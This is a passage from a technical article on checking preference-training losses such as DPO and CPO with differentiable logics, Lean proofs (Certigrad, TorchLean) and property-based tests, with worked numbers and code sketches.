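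The solution is to use two formulas, one for each answer. The formula for the preferred answer covers the rows where that answer is valid, which add up to 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, or $w$. The formula for the rejected answer covers the rows where that answer is valid, which add up to 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60, or $l$. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\log(w/l))$, which is exactly CPO. Both totals include the row where both answers are valid and leave out the row where neither is.

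A *preference structure* expresses the two formulas as one rule with two constraints. For CPO, the rule is the if-then sentence above. One constraint excludes the row where neither answer is valid, and the other counts the row where both answers are valid toward both sides.

DPO needs two more statements, about whether the reference policy considers each answer valid. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the reference policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. The formula for the preferred side is "the policy considers the preferred answer valid, and the reference policy considers the rejected answer valid", which has probability $w\,r_l$. The formula for the rejected side has the two answers exchanged, so its probability is $l\,r_w$. The logarithm of their ratio is

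$$\log\frac{w\,r_l}{l\,r_w} = \log\frac{w}{r_w} - \log\frac{l}{r_l}$$

This is DPO's margin, so multiplying it by $\beta$ and applying $-\log\sigma$ gives the DPO loss.

Translating a loss into logic is mechanical. Multiplication becomes "and", subtraction from 1 becomes "not", and addition becomes "or" if the added terms can't be true together. Richardson and colleagues prove that compiling the resulting formula gives back the original loss.

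### Where the 4.3 billion variants come from

Four statements give 16 rows. Each row can count for the preferred side, the rejected side, both or neither, so there are

$$4^{16} = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

possible preference structures. With two statements, as in CPO, there are only $4^4 = 256$.

This is an upper bound because some of the structures are useless. If both sides count the same rows, for example, the loss is constant. Swapping the two sides of any structure gives another structure, so the total includes a version of DPO that trains the policy towards the rejected answer, and the logic can express that loss as precisely as the correct one.

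Adding rows to the preferred side or removing them from the rejected side never raises the loss, so some of the losses have a fixed order. The table below gives five losses for the example pair with $\beta = 1$.

| Loss | Rows counted for the preferred side | Rows counted for the rejected side | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood baseline | Only the preferred answer valid | All others | 2.12 |
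| ORPO (a published method) | Only the preferred answer valid | Only the rejected answer valid | 1.50 |
| CPO | Preferred answer valid | Rejected answer valid | 1.10 |
| cCPO (new) | Preferred answer valid | Only the rejected answer valid | 0.88 |
| The if-then rule alone (new) | All but one | Only the rejected answer valid | 0.54 |

Programmers can use the order as a quick test of their code. If the code for CPO ever returns a lower value than the code for cCPO on the same pair, at least one of them has a bug.

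### How the new losses performed

Richardson and colleagues trained Qwen-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on about 60,000 preference pairs. They tuned the settings for each loss, then used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with CPO.

cCPO scored at least as well as CPO on 52.0% of the prompts. The if-then rule alone did so on 46.0%, and two other new losses on 46.1% and 48.9%. This is weak evidence that cCPO is any better, because ties count as wins, and two equally good models would therefore score above 50%. The same reward model also chose the settings for each loss. Richardson and colleagues themselves describe cCPO only as competitive and the study as a test of feasibility.

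Results varied more between types of prompt. One new loss scored 57.9% on prompts from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, but 34.7% on questions with false premises. Richardson and colleagues suggest that different kinds of preference data may need different rules.

The way the if-then rule failed is the more useful result. The rule also holds when neither answer is valid (the fourth row of its truth table), and during training the probabilities of both answers fell towards zero. Richardson and colleagues call this an *unintentional alignment shortcut*. Anyone can predict it from the truth table before training starts.

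The rule also depends on using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without it, a rejected answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The rule is then almost certain to hold whatever the policy does with the preferred answer, so the gradient is nearly zero.

### Differentiable logics

Semantic loss is one way to turn logic into a loss. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a *differentiable logic* more generally as a syntax for writing specifications together with a function that translates them into losses.

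DL2, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, is built around comparisons between numbers. It translates $a \le b$ into $\max(a-b, 0)$, which is zero when the comparison holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. A team could specify that the log-ratio of the preferred answer must exceed that of the rejected answer by at least 10. DL2 turns this into

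$$\max\big(10 - [h(y_w) - h(y_l)],\ 0\big)$$

With the earlier margin of 3, the loss is 7. This loss function is 10 times TRL's "hinge" loss at $\beta = 0.1$, but the required margin is explicit in the specification.

*Vehicle* (2024) presents a language that uses one specification for several purposes. A typical specification limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Vehicle compiles this into a loss for training, a query for an automatic verifier that checks the trained network, and a form that a proof assistant can use. The verifier is necessary because training towards a constraint doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies it. The paper demonstrates Vehicle on a car controller, which it describes as a toy scenario.

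### One sentence, three gradients

Logicians have several accepted ways of giving "if … then" a value between 0 and 1. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, worked out the gradients of five of them. Here are three, applied to "if the rejected answer is valid, so is the preferred one", with $w = 0.3$ and $l = 0.6$ as before:

| Translation | Truth value | Upward push on $w$ | Downward push on $l$ |
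|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: $1 - l + lw$ | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gödel: 1 if $l \le w$, otherwise $w$ | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Kleene–Dienes: the larger of $1-l$ and $w$ | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

All three translations agree with ordinary logic when $w$ and $l$ are 0 or 1. In between, the Gödel version only raises the preferred answer's probability, while the Kleene–Dienes version, at these values, only lowers the rejected answer's. The Gödel version is a poor choice for safety training if the rejected answer contains instructions for making a weapon, because it doesn't directly push that answer's probability down. Nothing in the English sentence favors one translation over another.

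van Krieken and colleagues tested the translations on recognising handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images and logical rules for the rest. Training on the labels alone gave 95.0% accuracy. Adding the rules raised this to 96.9% with Reichenbach's translation and lowered it to 90.6% with Gödel's.

In the fuzzy logic that Richardson and colleagues use for comparison, rewording a rule can change its loss. When $w$ is smaller than $l$, "if L then W" has the value $w/l$, which is 0.5 here. "Not L, or W" means the same in ordinary logic but has the value 0.58. Weighted model counting always gives equivalent rules the same loss, because they hold in the same rows.

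### Checking the logics in a proof assistant

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, wrote seven such logics in the proof assistant Rocq and proved which properties each one has. No logic has all the desirable ones. Some of them even conflict, as Varnai and Dimarogonas had already proved for three properties of "and":

- Repeating a constraint shouldn't change the result.
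- Grouping the constraints differently shouldn't change it either.
- When all the constraints are equally far from holding, an improvement in any one of them should improve the whole.

DL2 adds the losses of the constraints. Addition has the second and third properties, but repeating a constraint doubles its weight. Using only the worst constraint's loss has the first two properties, but improving one of two equally bad constraints then leaves the loss unchanged.

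The work in Rocq also exposed mistakes in earlier proofs on paper. Fuzzy logics use truth values from 0 to 1, so comparisons between ordinary numbers need rescaling. Affeldt and colleagues had not written a proof that their rescaling was correct because they thought it was obvious, but it was incorrect.

Such details matter for preference losses. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the truth value of $x \le y$ as

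$$1 - \max\left(\frac{x-y}{x+y},\ 0\right)$$

and requires $x$ and $y$ to be between 0 and 1. Suppose a programmer overlooks this and uses the formula on log-probabilities, which are negative, to express "rejected ≤ preferred". If the rejected answer has a log-probability of −1 and the preferred answer −3, the ranking is wrong, but the formula gives 1, or completely true. If the values are exchanged, the ranking is right and the formula gives 0.5. Training would therefore penalise only correct rankings. A type for numbers between 0 and 1 would catch the mistake.

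*Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that generating loss code from a formal specification removes transcription errors. It reports that the code for an earlier paper on training with logical rules was incomplete and differed from that paper's mathematics. Chevallier and colleagues instead define the loss and its derivative in the proof assistant Isabelle, prove both correct, and generate the code from those definitions. They tested their system on motion planning, where a program can check from the coordinates whether a path obeys a rule.

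### Rewards for sequences of events

Chevallier and colleagues use a form of *temporal logic*, which includes words such as "always" and "eventually". In reinforcement learning, it can specify a task such as "run the tests before submitting, and never edit the test files". *Skill Machines* (2022) explains how to turn many such formulas into a *reward machine*, a small table of states that records progress and gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the task. If the agent also sees the machine's state, the reward no longer depends on hidden history, and standard learning algorithms apply. The paper assumes a deterministic environment to ensure that the best policy for this reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, with no restrictions on the environment,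 an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many steps only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. "Submit within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually submit" doesn't. These methods suit tasks where code can detect each event, such as an edit to a test file, but code has no such test for whether an answer is helpful.

### What preference training would gain

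The best argument for specifications is that they make differences between losses easy to see. Method names are a poor guide. CPO above stands for Contrastive Preference Optimization, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* uses the same abbreviation for a different method, Constrained Preference Optimization. Two truth tables would show a reviewer at once that the losses differ, and in which cases. They can also reveal a shortcut, such as making both answers unlikely, before anyone starts a training run.

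Compiling the loss can also prevent mistakes like the missing minus sign in the GPT-2 paper's printed formula. The compiler adds the logarithm and the minus sign, so a team can check them once instead of in every new loss.

Deriving the loss from a formal specification helps little with DPO, because DPO's core is one line of code that a numerical example can test. The approach is more useful to people who invent new losses, since even the formula for the if-then rule is awkward enough that a person could easily get it wrong.

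The logic also leaves out many details that cause bugs in practice. Before translating a loss, Richardson and colleagues remove $\beta$, extra loss terms and the choice between summing and averaging over tokens. SimPO averages and DPO sums, but they have the same logical structure, so a DPO implementation that averages by mistake could still match DPO's logical specification.

### What a formula can't settle

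The case against relying on specifications is that nobody has shown that these formulas express what people want. Richardson and colleagues started from losses that already worked, looked for the logic behind them, and found that DPO's constraints are "hard to justify from first principles". Of the four new losses, the one based on a plain if-then sentence, the rule that is easiest to defend in English, had the lowest score.

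A correct implementation of DPO can also favour the wrong answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proves that DPO matches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only if the optimal RLHF policy prefers the answers that people prefer. The paper reports that this assumption often does not hold in practice. When it doesn't, the DPO loss can fall while the policy continues to prefer rejected answers.

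For example, suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer 0.5. Training changes these to 0.05 and 0.4. The margin is now $\log 5 - \log 0.8 \approx 1.83$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.606. The policy is still eight times as likely to give the rejected answer. DPO measures improvement over the reference policy, so a proof that the code computes DPO would still succeed.

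The formulas take the labels "preferred" and "rejected" as given, as do the tags in the typed DPO loss. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that noisy or reversed labels can distort a policy trained with DPO.

Disagreement between people is harder still, because there may be no correct label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that DPO finds the policy whose implied reward best explains the observed choices. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B. The majority's pairs give the rule "if B is valid, so is A", and the minority's give "if A is valid, so is B". Both rules hold if the answers are both valid or both invalid. The core CPO loss, trained on all 100 pairs, makes A 1.5 times as likely as B. That ratio comes from the logarithm in the loss and appears in neither rule.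 A team might want the model to always give A, or to ask which answer the user wants, and the team has to choose before it can write the specification.

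## What has been proved about training code?

After a team has chosen a formula, it can try to prove that its code computes that formula. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of such a proof. In Lean, the proof assistant that Pock and colleagues tried to use for tensor shapes, a developer can write a function, state a theorem about it and prove the theorem in the same file.

### How a failed proof finds a bug

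*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) explains the method with the *softplus* function, $\log(1+e^a)$. The DPO loss is this function with $a$ set to minus $\beta$ times the margin, because $-\log\sigma(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose a programmer needs the derivative of softplus and writes $1/(1+e^a)$. The specification is a separate line: a function $f$ is correct if $f(a)$ equals the derivative of softplus at $a$, for every real number $a$. The programmer then tries to prove that the code meets the specification, using commands called *tactics*. One tactic replaces names with their definitions, and another applies the rules of calculus. The goal that remains is

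$$\frac{1}{1+e^a} = \frac{e^a}{1+e^a}$$

which is false unless $a = 0$. No tactic can finish the proof, but the right-hand side is the code that the programmer should have written. With that correction, the same tactics succeed.

This bug would be hard to notice in DPO because the policy would still move towards the preferred answer and the loss would probably still fall. But the pairs would get the same wrong weights as under $\log \sigma(r_l - r_w)$, the bad loss that passes a monotonicity check.

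### The trusted base

Lean turns the tactics into a complete formal proof, which a small program called the *kernel* checks. People can trust the proof without understanding it, but they have to trust everything the proof depends on. This *trusted base* includes the kernel, any axioms the developers added, and whatever turns the Lean program into running code.

Axioms are risky because a single false one can make every theorem provable. Selsam and colleagues give the example of assuming $x/x = 1$ without requiring that $x$ isn't zero. Then

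$$0 = 0 \cdot 1 = 0 \cdot \frac{0}{0} = \frac{0 \cdot 0}{0} = \frac{0}{0} = 1$$

and from $0 = 1$ one can prove that any program is correct.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports Lean proofs of five results about a self-supervised training objective, with no uses of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Some standard results were not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so the paper adds them as axioms and lists them all. Lean's kernel has checked that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but it hasn't checked the axioms themselves. The proofs are about the objective's mathematics, so they would still hold if the training code had a bug.

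### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues went beyond softplus and built Certigrad, a system for training models that make random choices. It works on the stochastic computation graphs of Schulman and colleagues. Its main theorem is that, for a graph $g$ with parameters $\theta$ and random values $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{bprop}(g, \theta, X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(g, X)\big]$$

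The function `bprop` computes a gradient from one set of samples. The theorem is that these gradients are unbiased, so it covers both the path-wise and score-function parts.

The developers began with a `bprop` that always returned zero, and used the points where the proof got stuck to decide what the code should do. They then wrote a faster version that stored intermediate results and handled several parameters at once, and tried to prove that it matched the slower one. This attempt exposed two mistakes in the new code, one conceptual and one syntactic, even though the code was short and simple.

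It also exposed mistakes in the theorem. As first written, the theorem was false for graphs in which two nodes had the same identifier, and it didn't require certain nodes to be differentiable. When the developers later replaced some convenient but unsound axioms, they found that the theorem also had to require the integrals to exist and the derivative to be able to move inside them. Neither of these two requirements led to a change in the code. Anyone who uses Certigrad on a new model has to prove that the model meets all the conditions, and the developers wrote a tactic that does this automatically for typical models.

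Selsam and colleagues motivate the work with a sign error that could occur in a KL penalty. Code for such a penalty may need the average of $\log \mathcal{N}(x; 0, 1)$, the log-density of a standard normal distribution, when $x$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The correct result is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 + \log 2\pi\big)$$

but it is easy to write $-\mu^2$ by mistake. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the correct value is −3.42 and the wrong one is 0.58. Maximising the correct expression pulls $\mu$ towards zero, and maximising the wrong one pushes it away. Certigrad includes a program transformation that replaces a sampled KL divergence between normal distributions with its exact formula, and the developers proved once that this never changes the objective.

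Certigrad was tested on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a random code and reconstruct them. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with both systems running on two CPU cores, the loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, and each pass over the data took 7% longer. This is good evidence that proved code needn't be slow, since Lean checks the proof once, before training. But it is weak evidence about large models, because the networks were small and most of the running time went into matrix multiplication, which Certigrad leaves to Eigen, an ordinary C++ library.

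Certigrad's theorem assumes that Eigen is correct, that floating-point numbers behave like real numbers, and that the sampling procedure for each basic random distribution matches its mathematical density. Those distributions are continuous, so someone would have to add a discrete one for choosing tokens from a vocabulary before the theorem could apply to a language model.

### Turning a random program into an ordinary function

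Proofs about programs that use randomness are awkward because Lean functions always return the same output for the same input. Certigrad handled this by defining a small language for sampling inside Lean. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) removes the randomness from the program instead. Its translator rewrites the program as an ordinary function whose extra inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn in advance.

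For example, a program might choose an acceptance rate $\theta$ at random and then accept an applicant with probability $\theta$. The translated version takes two numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$, sets $\theta = u_1$, and accepts the applicant if $u_2 \le \theta$. Lean can run and simplify this function like any other. The translator also proves that the function is *measurable*, a technical condition that probabilities need to make sense and that is tedious to prove by hand.

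Tristan and colleagues used this method to prove two theorems. The first is a textbook result that a learning algorithm for *decision stumps*, classifiers with a single threshold, becomes accurate with high probability given enough examples. Writing the proof in Lean revealed errors and missing details in several published explanations of the result. The second is that a statistical model used to test for discrimination meets a fairness criterion. Neither theorem is about gradients, but the first shows that a proof can cover a learning algorithm's accuracy as well as what it computes.

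A language model's sampling could be written in the same form, with one number $u$ choosing each token. This would make it easier to state theorems about the answers a policy writes. It wouldn't make the path-wise gradient useful, because the token would still change only in jumps.

### One graph for training and proving

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a PyTorch-like Lean library in which users define layers, choose an optimiser and run a training loop. Each tensor's type contains its shape, and broadcasting is an explicit operation, so the code that accidentally produced the three-by-three table of reward errors would not type-check.

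Verification tools often work on an exported copy of a model, and the copy may differ from the program that runs. TorchLean uses the same graph of operations to run a model, differentiate it and prove properties of it. It can also run operations immediately, as PyTorch does, and record them. George and colleagues prove that every recorded run corresponds to a graph with the same values and gradients. They also prove that TorchLean correctly translates a program into a graph before running it, but only for a simple class of programs.

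The central theorem is about backpropagation. For a graph $G$ with input $x$,

$$\text{backprop}(G, x, s) = \big(DG(x)\big)^{\top} s$$

where $DG(x)$ is the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs. If the only output is a loss and $s$ is 1, the right-hand side is the gradient of the loss. The proof first shows that each operation's own rule is correct and then that the algorithm combines the rules correctly. The second step matters when several later operations use the same value. In $x^2 + 3x$ at $x = 2$, the two terms contribute 4 and 3, and the gradient is 7. Code that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 3.

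The original proofs covered matrix multiplication, softplus, log-softmax (which turns a language model's raw scores into log-probabilities) and attention without a mask, but not the masked decoder blocks that language models use or complete GPT-style models. By November 2026 the coverage was wider. According to TorchLean's overview page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, every operator with a fixed number of inputs has a *certificate*, a proof that its gradient rule gives the true derivative. Some certificates have conditions, such as a nonzero divisor. The library rejects certificates that prove nothing, such as `backward = backward`.

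This theorem covers less than Certigrad's, because the tokens a policy has sampled are fixed inputs to the graph. For example, if a team puts the plain KL estimate in the loss, the theorem still holds, but the penalty has no effect. Only a theorem about the gradient of the average, like Certigrad's, rules out this bug.

### Rounding and GPU code in TorchLean

Users can run the same TorchLean model with different kinds of numbers. Proofs about gradients use exact real numbers. For rounding, the library defines 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, including overflow and special values such as infinity and NaN ("not a number"). George and colleagues prove that, as long as no infinity or NaN appears, each basic operation in this arithmetic gives the exact result rounded to 32 bits.

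Running a program in that arithmetic is very slow. One step in a search for a stable robot-style controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. The newer version can prove limits on the rounding error without running the program. TorchLean has such a limit for a transformer block, though the user must supply bounds on the weights and on the exact intermediate values.

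The proofs don't cover GPU code, which large models need. On a CPU, TorchLean runs the gradient rules that the certificates cover. On a GPU, LibTorch, the C++ library behind PyTorch, computes each operation's value and gradient, and TorchLean only sets the order of the operations and adds up their gradient contributions. A GPU run therefore uses PyTorch's rule for softplus instead of the proved one, and the user has to assume that the two agree.

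### TorchLean's reinforcement-learning objectives

TorchLean includes the loss for PPO. TorchLean's *Autograd Policy-Gradient Objectives* defines it as

$$-\,\text{mean}(L_{\text{clip}}) + c_v \cdot \text{MSE}(v, v_{\text{target}}) - c_e \cdot \text{mean}(\text{entropy})$$

$L_{\text{clip}}$ is the clipped product of the importance ratio and the advantage. The middle term trains a second network to predict returns, and the last term rewards the policy for staying random. Because the formula is a Lean definition, people can prove theorems about it.

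The types in this definition check the arguments' shapes but not their roles. The old log-probabilities and the advantages are neighbouring arguments with the same type, one number per sample. The policy's scores and the chosen actions also share a type. A caller who swaps either pair gets no error, just as with the untyped DPO loss.

The published theorems about these objectives are modest. TorchLean's *RL Core Proofs* lists six, all about the lengths of lists. One proves that the function for discounted returns gives one return per reward, but a function that returned zero for every reward would also satisfy this theorem. Another proves that when a function is given lists of advantages and values of different lengths, its output is as long as the shorter list. If a bug elsewhere has lost one of 1,000 values, the function drops an advantage without warning and still satisfies the theorem.

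TorchLean's *Reinforcement Learning Stack* also describes deeper theorems about a different part of reinforcement learning, Bellman updates, which estimate the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. If the discount factor is 0.9 and two tables of estimates differ by at most 10, they differ by at most 9 after an update. Repeated updates therefore approach a single correct table. This is a standard result about known environments, and it doesn't show that PPO's loss has the right sign or gradient. The documentation contains no claim that PPO converges.

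PPO's loss takes the smaller of two numbers, the advantage times the ratio and the advantage times the clipped ratio. The backpropagation theorem applies to this loss, but the paper's rule for differentiating a minimum requires the two numbers to differ. On the first update after generating answers, the old and current policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the two numbers are equal. The gradient is still correct whichever number the code differentiates, because both have the same derivative at that point. But the general rule doesn't prove this, so the clipped objective would need a separate proof.

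TorchLean's documentation of these objectives does not include any preference loss, such as DPO or the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models. Other recent Lean projects on reinforcement learning, such as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), concern the theory of the algorithms, not training code. There seems to be no published machine-checked proof about a DPO implementation.

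### What a theorem about DPO could state

DPO is an easier target than PPO because it learns from a fixed set of answers, so its loss needs no sampling. The sketch below is a possible specification in Lean. `code` is the implementation, and each answer has $T$ positions, some of which may be padding added to make all the answers in a batch equally long.

```lean
import Mathlib

structure Answer (T : ℕ) where
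  policy : Fin T → ℝ     -- log-probability of each token
  ref    : Fin T → ℝ
  mask   : Fin T → Bool  -- true for the answer's own tokens

variable {T : ℕ}

noncomputable def logRatio (a : Answer T) : ℝ :=
  ∑ t, if a.mask t then a.policy t - a.ref t else 0

def SameAnswer (a b : Answer T) : Prop :=
  a.mask = b.mask ∧ ∀ t : Fin T, a.mask t = true →
    a.policy t = b.policy t ∧ a.ref t = b.ref t

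structure CorrectDPO (code : ℝ → Answer T → Answer T → ℝ) : Prop where
  formula : ∀ (β : ℝ) (w l : Answer T),
    code β w l =
      Real.log (1 + Real.exp (-(β * (logRatio w - logRatio l))))
  preferred : ∀ (β : ℝ) (w l : Answer T) (t : Fin T),
    0 < β → w.mask t = true →
    deriv (fun x : ℝ =>
      code β { w with policy := Function.update w.policy t x } l)
      (w.policy t) < 0
  rejected : ∀ (β : ℝ) (w l : Answer T) (t : Fin T),
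    0 < β → l.mask t = true →
    0 < deriv (fun x : ℝ =>
      code β w { l with policy := Function.update l.policy t x })
      (l.policy t)
  padding : ∀ (β : ℝ) (w w' l l' : Answer T),
    SameAnswer w w' → SameAnswer l l' → code β w l = code β w' l'
```

The `formula` condition requires the code to equal the DPO loss for every input, but the calculation can be arranged in any correct way. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, for example, first compares the two answers under each model and then subtracts, as torchtune does. The typed roles needed an extra type for that order, but in Lean a few lines of algebra show that it gives the same result.

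The `preferred` and `rejected` conditions fix the signs of the loss's derivatives. Raising a token's log-probability must lower the loss if the token is in the preferred answer and increase it if the token is in the rejected answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 3, the derivatives are −0.0426 and +0.0426, respectively.

The `padding` condition requires that the loss not depend on the values in the padding positions. It has the same form as noninterference, with padding in place of the chain of thought. The RLHF Book's lecture on implementation lists wrong masking among the hardest bugs because it causes no error message.

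The other three conditions follow from `formula`, but they are useful for checking that the formula itself is right. If someone had copied a loss with a missing minus sign, as in the GPT-2 paper, the code could match the formula exactly, but the proofs of `preferred` and `rejected` would fail.

### Which parts of the proof exist already

TorchLean could support most of this specification. The worked example on its overview page proves that the derivative of softplus is $e^a/(1+e^a)$. This value is always between 0 and 1, so multiplying it by $-\beta$ or $\beta$ gives the two signs. TorchLean also has derivative rules for log-softmax and sums.

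A proof by George and colleagues is also a close template for the padding proof. It concerns models that learn by predicting hidden parts of their input, with a loss that sums terms only at selected positions. They prove that if two sets of targets agree at those positions, the losses are equal. A DPO version would need the same argument for log-probabilities.

The model that produces those log-probabilities is harder to verify. If its attention mask lets real tokens attend to padding, the padding changes the log-probabilities before they reach the loss, even though the `padding` condition still holds. A complete theorem would have to start from the tokens and cover the whole transformer. TorchLean's specification of attention includes the mask, so it is a good basis for such a theorem.

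Proofs about Lean code also don't automatically apply to the code that teams use. TorchLean can import a computation from PyTorch and check its structure and types, but PyTorch still runs the program and computes the gradients. According to the project's overview page, these checks don't prove that the imported graph matches the Python program. A proof about a Lean version of DPO would therefore not be a proof about TRL's version.

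### Correct proofs and wrong runs

A proof about real numbers can miss failures that occur in floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit floats, $e^a$ overflows to infinity when $a$ is above about 88.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when the margin is below −887, which is possible for answers of 1,000 tokens or more. The proved derivative $e^a/(1+e^a)$ should then be almost exactly 1, but a program that computes it as written divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. PyTorch's log-sigmoid function avoids the problem by rearranging the calculation.

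Masks have a similar problem. Over the real numbers, multiplying a padding position by 0 removes it, so this code satisfies the `padding` condition. But in floating-point arithmetic, 0 times minus infinity is NaN, so one padding token with a log-probability of minus infinity can make the loss NaN for the whole batch.

Mathlib's conventions can also mislead. To make every function return a value, Mathlib defines $x/0$ as 0 and $\log 0$ as 0. If a prompt is so long that no answer tokens fit, the average loss over the answer is $0/0$, which is 0 in Lean and NaN in PyTorch. A token with probability 0 has a log-probability of 0 in Lean, the same as a token that is certain to appear. To exclude this meaningless case, theorems about log-probabilities should require the probabilities to be positive.

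GPU code introduces errors unrelated to the formula. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the rounded result from one run to the next, and George and colleagues treat this as an assumption about the hardware and settings. The equivalence proofs for parallel training plans also assume that the GPU code is correct. Rounding can also discard the update computed from a correct gradient, as in the 16-bit run that Wen and colleagues describe.

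The theorem also doesn't cover the data. `CorrectDPO` holds even if the caller passes the rejected answer first, because both answers have the type `Answer T`. It also holds if the labels in the file are reversed. The specification allows any mask, so all four conditions would hold with the GLM-5.3-Flash mask that left out the end-of-reply token. Preventing that omission requires another condition that defines which tokens belong to the answer.

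Finally, the theorem may not mean what its readers think. Lean can check a proof automatically, but *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* points out that human experts generally have to check whether the formal statement captures the intended meaning. For example, TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention, a fast method that computes attention block by block, equals ordinary attention. In the paper's simplified listing, the fast version is defined as ordinary attention, so the two are equal by definition. George and colleagues state clearly that this proves nothing about the GPU code, but someone who saw only the theorem's name could easily believe otherwise.

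The sign conditions for DPO are easy to misread too. Each describes the effect of changing one log-probability alone, but a real model's parameters affect both answers. Suppose that raising one parameter by a small amount raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected answer's by 3. The optimiser can increase the margin only by lowering the parameter. Lowering it by the same amount reduces the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected answer's by 3, so the margin grows by 2. Training has then made the preferred answer less likely, even though the code meets every condition in `CorrectDPO`.

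## How do types and proofs compare with tests and reference runs?

The conditions in the Lean specification for DPO can also serve as tests. Instead of proving that padding never affects the loss, a programmer can change the padding in a few thousand random examples and check whether the loss changes. Passing this test doesn't rule out a bug on other examples, but it takes seconds, requires no Lean, and runs the same PyTorch code the team will train with.

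### Properties of a DPO loss

In *property-based testing*, a programmer states a rule, and a library generates many inputs that might break it. One rule for DPO concerns swapping the two answers. The margin then changes sign, and the loss must rise by exactly $\beta$ times the original margin. In the earlier example, with a margin of 3 and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss went from 0.554 to 0.854, a rise of 0.3. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the rule looks like this:

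```python
import torch
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

log_probs = st.lists(st.floats(-100, 0), min_size=4, max_size=4)

@given(log_probs)
def test_swapping_the_answers(values):
    pw, pl, rw, rl = torch.tensor(values, dtype=torch.float64)
    loss = dpo_loss(pw, pl, rw, rl, beta=0.1)
    swapped = dpo_loss(pl, pw, rl, rw, beta=0.1)
    margin = (pw - rw) - (pl - rl)
    assert torch.isclose(swapped - loss, 0.1 * margin, atol=1e-9)
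```

A few more rules cover most of the ways to get this loss wrong:

| Property | Errors it exposes | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| If the policy equals the reference policy, the loss is log 2 | A missing reference term; a policy term paired with the wrong reference term | Swapped answers |
| Swapping the answers raises the loss by $\beta$ times the margin | Wrong signs and roles; log-ratios averaged over tokens instead of summed | A loss with the wrong weights, $\log\sigma(r_l - r_w)$ |
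| Raising any token's log-probability lowers the loss if the token is in the preferred answer and raises it if it is in the rejected one | Wrong signs and roles; a mask that leaves out answer tokens | Wrong weights |
| Changing the padding has no effect | A mask that includes padding | A mask that leaves out answer tokens |
| The loss of a batch is the average of its pairs' separate losses | Accidental broadcasting; a wrong divisor | Any error within a pair |

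A test can catch code that averages over tokens instead of summing only if it starts from token log-probabilities and adds them up itself. The mask tests likewise need answer boundaries that don't come from the code under test.

The rules work best together. The loss $\log\sigma(r_l - r_w)$ satisfies the swap and sign rules but breaks the first rule, because it returns −0.693 at zero margin. A wrong loss can still satisfy all five rules. One example is $\log 2 - \beta m/2$, where $m$ is the margin. It gives every pair the same weight, however well the policy already ranks the answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 3, it returns 0.543 instead of the correct 0.554, so a single value worked out by hand is enough to reject it.

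The swap test can also catch a bad setting. With label smoothing of $\varepsilon$, the swap should raise the loss by $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta m$. In the example, the loss should rise by 0.24 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but if a user enters 0.9 by mistake, it falls by 0.24.

None of these tests would detect a training loop that passes answers in the wrong order to a correct loss function. To detect that bug, a programmer can give the data loader a small made-up file in which prompt 17 has the answers "good 17" and "bad 17", and check what the loss function receives. This would reveal swapped fields and answers that the loader matched to the wrong prompts when shuffling, but not wrong labels in the real file.

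### Gradient checks and random samples

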